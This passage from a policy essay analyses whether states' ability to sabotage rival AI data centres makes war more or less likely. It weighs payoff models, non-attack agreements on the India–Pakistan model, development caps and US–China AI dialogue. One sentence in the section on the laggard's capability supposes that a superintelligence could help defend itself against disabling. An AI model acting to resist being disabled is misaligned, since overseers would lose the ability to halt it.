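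An owner could reduce this danger by moving military work to separate sites, as the Emirates may do with their mountains. A rival could then strike the research campus without touching military systems, and the victim would have less reason to fear something worse. But the ability to attack more precisely might also make a rival more willing to attack. Separation still looks better between two nuclear powers, because an unintended nuclear war would be far worse than an extra attack on a data centre.

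Training clusters abroad add another way for a dispute to spread. Brookings suggests that the United States could make new security commitments to the countries that host its clusters. A strike on a cluster might then oblige the United States to join a war it would otherwise have avoided.

### Could the capability make war less likely?

The best argument for building the capability is that both states would race less if each could stop the other. *Against racing to AGI* describes the choice as advocates of racing see it, using numbers that only rank the outcomes. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the state left behind can use sabotage to cut the lone racer's result to 2, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average whenever sabotage works more than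 half the time. A state that trusts its rival to hold back would then hold back too.

This makes restraint more likely but does not guarantee it. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because its payoff is 2 if it races and 0 if it holds back. The threat therefore has to come with some way to reassure each side that the other will hold back, and the secrecy around a strike capability makes that harder.

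The capability might also solve Powell's problem. The leader cannot promise never to exploit its superintelligence, but it may not need to if the laggard will always be able to disable the system. The laggard could then safely wait and negotiate, and the leader would have a reason to offer good terms. This argument is stronger than simple deterrence, but it requires the capability to last. The leader can disperse, conceal and harden its AI, and a superintelligence could presumably help defend itself. If the laggard expects its power of sabotage to fade just when it will need it most, the capability gives it a reason to use force before then.

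Finally, a frightened state that can carry out a limited attack might do so instead of launching a larger one. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials had hoped Stuxnet would dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. Israel did not attack Iran's nuclear sites until 2025, though it had other reasons to wait, and the sabotage did not ultimately prevent a war.

Sabotage gives leaders an alternative to war, but states will use it more often than they would go to war, and it can itself lead to war. Suppose the chance of war over AI is 5 per cent if neither state can sabotage the other, and that the ability to do so cuts this to 2 per cent, not counting wars that sabotage starts. If there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them uses sabotage, and a 15 per cent chance that the victim's response then leads to war, this adds 4.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 6.5 per cent.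 The total would fall below 5 per cent only if fewer than one in ten acts of sabotage led to war.

All three arguments work best for limited, reversible sabotage that each state knows the other can carry out. They give much less support to a missile force that could destroy most of a rival's data centres in a day, because such a force would give the rival more reason to hide its compute and speed up its AI work.

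### A promise not to attack

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller's strategies for averting attacks on AI include reassurance as well as defence and threats. A state can offer openness or shared technology to make peace more attractive than an attack. It could also promise not to strike.

India and Pakistan provide the closest model. After Israel bombed Osirak, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement, in force since 1991, not to attack each other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else attack them. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites and their coordinates every January since 1992, despite the Kargil war of 1999. Neither is known to have struck a listed facility during their four days of fighting in May 2025.

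The agreement is short and has no inspectors. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and other sites by type, so neither side has to prove that a facility is peaceful. A similar agreement on AI could cover every data centre above a certain power, which would avoid arguments about whose work was running inside. The United States would reveal little by listing its largest sites, since Epoch AI has already published many of them. China would reveal more, but only about sites that satellites can probably see.

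A similar promise not to attack data centres may achieve less. Outside analysts suspected from the start that India and Pakistan had left enrichment plants off their lists of nuclear sites, and neither country could check the other's list. Both also had a strong reason to keep their promise, because radioactive material from a bombed reactor could drift across the border, a danger that wrecked data centres don't pose. A missile strike would be an obvious breach, but covert sabotage of a training run might look like an accident, so the promise would be weakest against the kind of attack that states are most likely to try.

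A non-attack agreement would not solve Powell's problem either. The laggard would have to give up its means of stopping the leader while the leader continued towards superintelligence. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement.

### Limits on AI development

Limits on development would deal with the laggard's fear more directly, because they would reduce the shift in power. In the earlier example, a cap that kept the declining state's chance of winning at 40 per cent, instead of letting it fall to 20, would make peace the better choice.

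Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They rate the risk of war as low in only one of their four scenarios, in which governments build the switch and then halt development together. They rate a world in which states rely on threats of sabotage as high-risk. These are the judgements of two researchers who already favour a halt, and they concede that the scheme would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. They also suggest that threats of sabotage could be a step towards an agreement with verification.

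Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about conventional arms control. They place AI in a "dead zone" for it because civilian and military uses are so mixed, and often so alike, that checking one would expose the other's secrets. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. This follows Jervis's reasoning, since a state has less to fear from a rival's commercial systems if it can tell them from military ones. Such standards would help less with superintelligence, which a company might develop on commercial hardware with no military customer.

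A cap on large data centres is probably the strongest limit a suspicious rival could verify today, though distributed training and better algorithms would weaken it over time.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments' own talks on AI have more modest aims. Their officials discussed AI alongside trade negotiations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, after President Trump received President Xi in Washington, the governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, but the two official descriptions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)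 are otherwise almost the same.

Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that they should go on to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

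The incident channel could help in the kind of crisis described above. If a large American campus failed without warning, a message from Beijing might help Washington decide whether the failure was an accident. China would have reason to deny sabotage whether or not it was guilty, so the message would be credible only if the two sides had already built up some trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

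Military hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. China suspended one in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 it agreed to restore the line, but the two sides used it little. Defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

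Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. Such a rule could slow an automated response to an attack on data centres and leave time to discover a mistake. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which makes verified limits unlikely while he is in office.

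United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has publicly proposed a promise not to attack the other's data centres.
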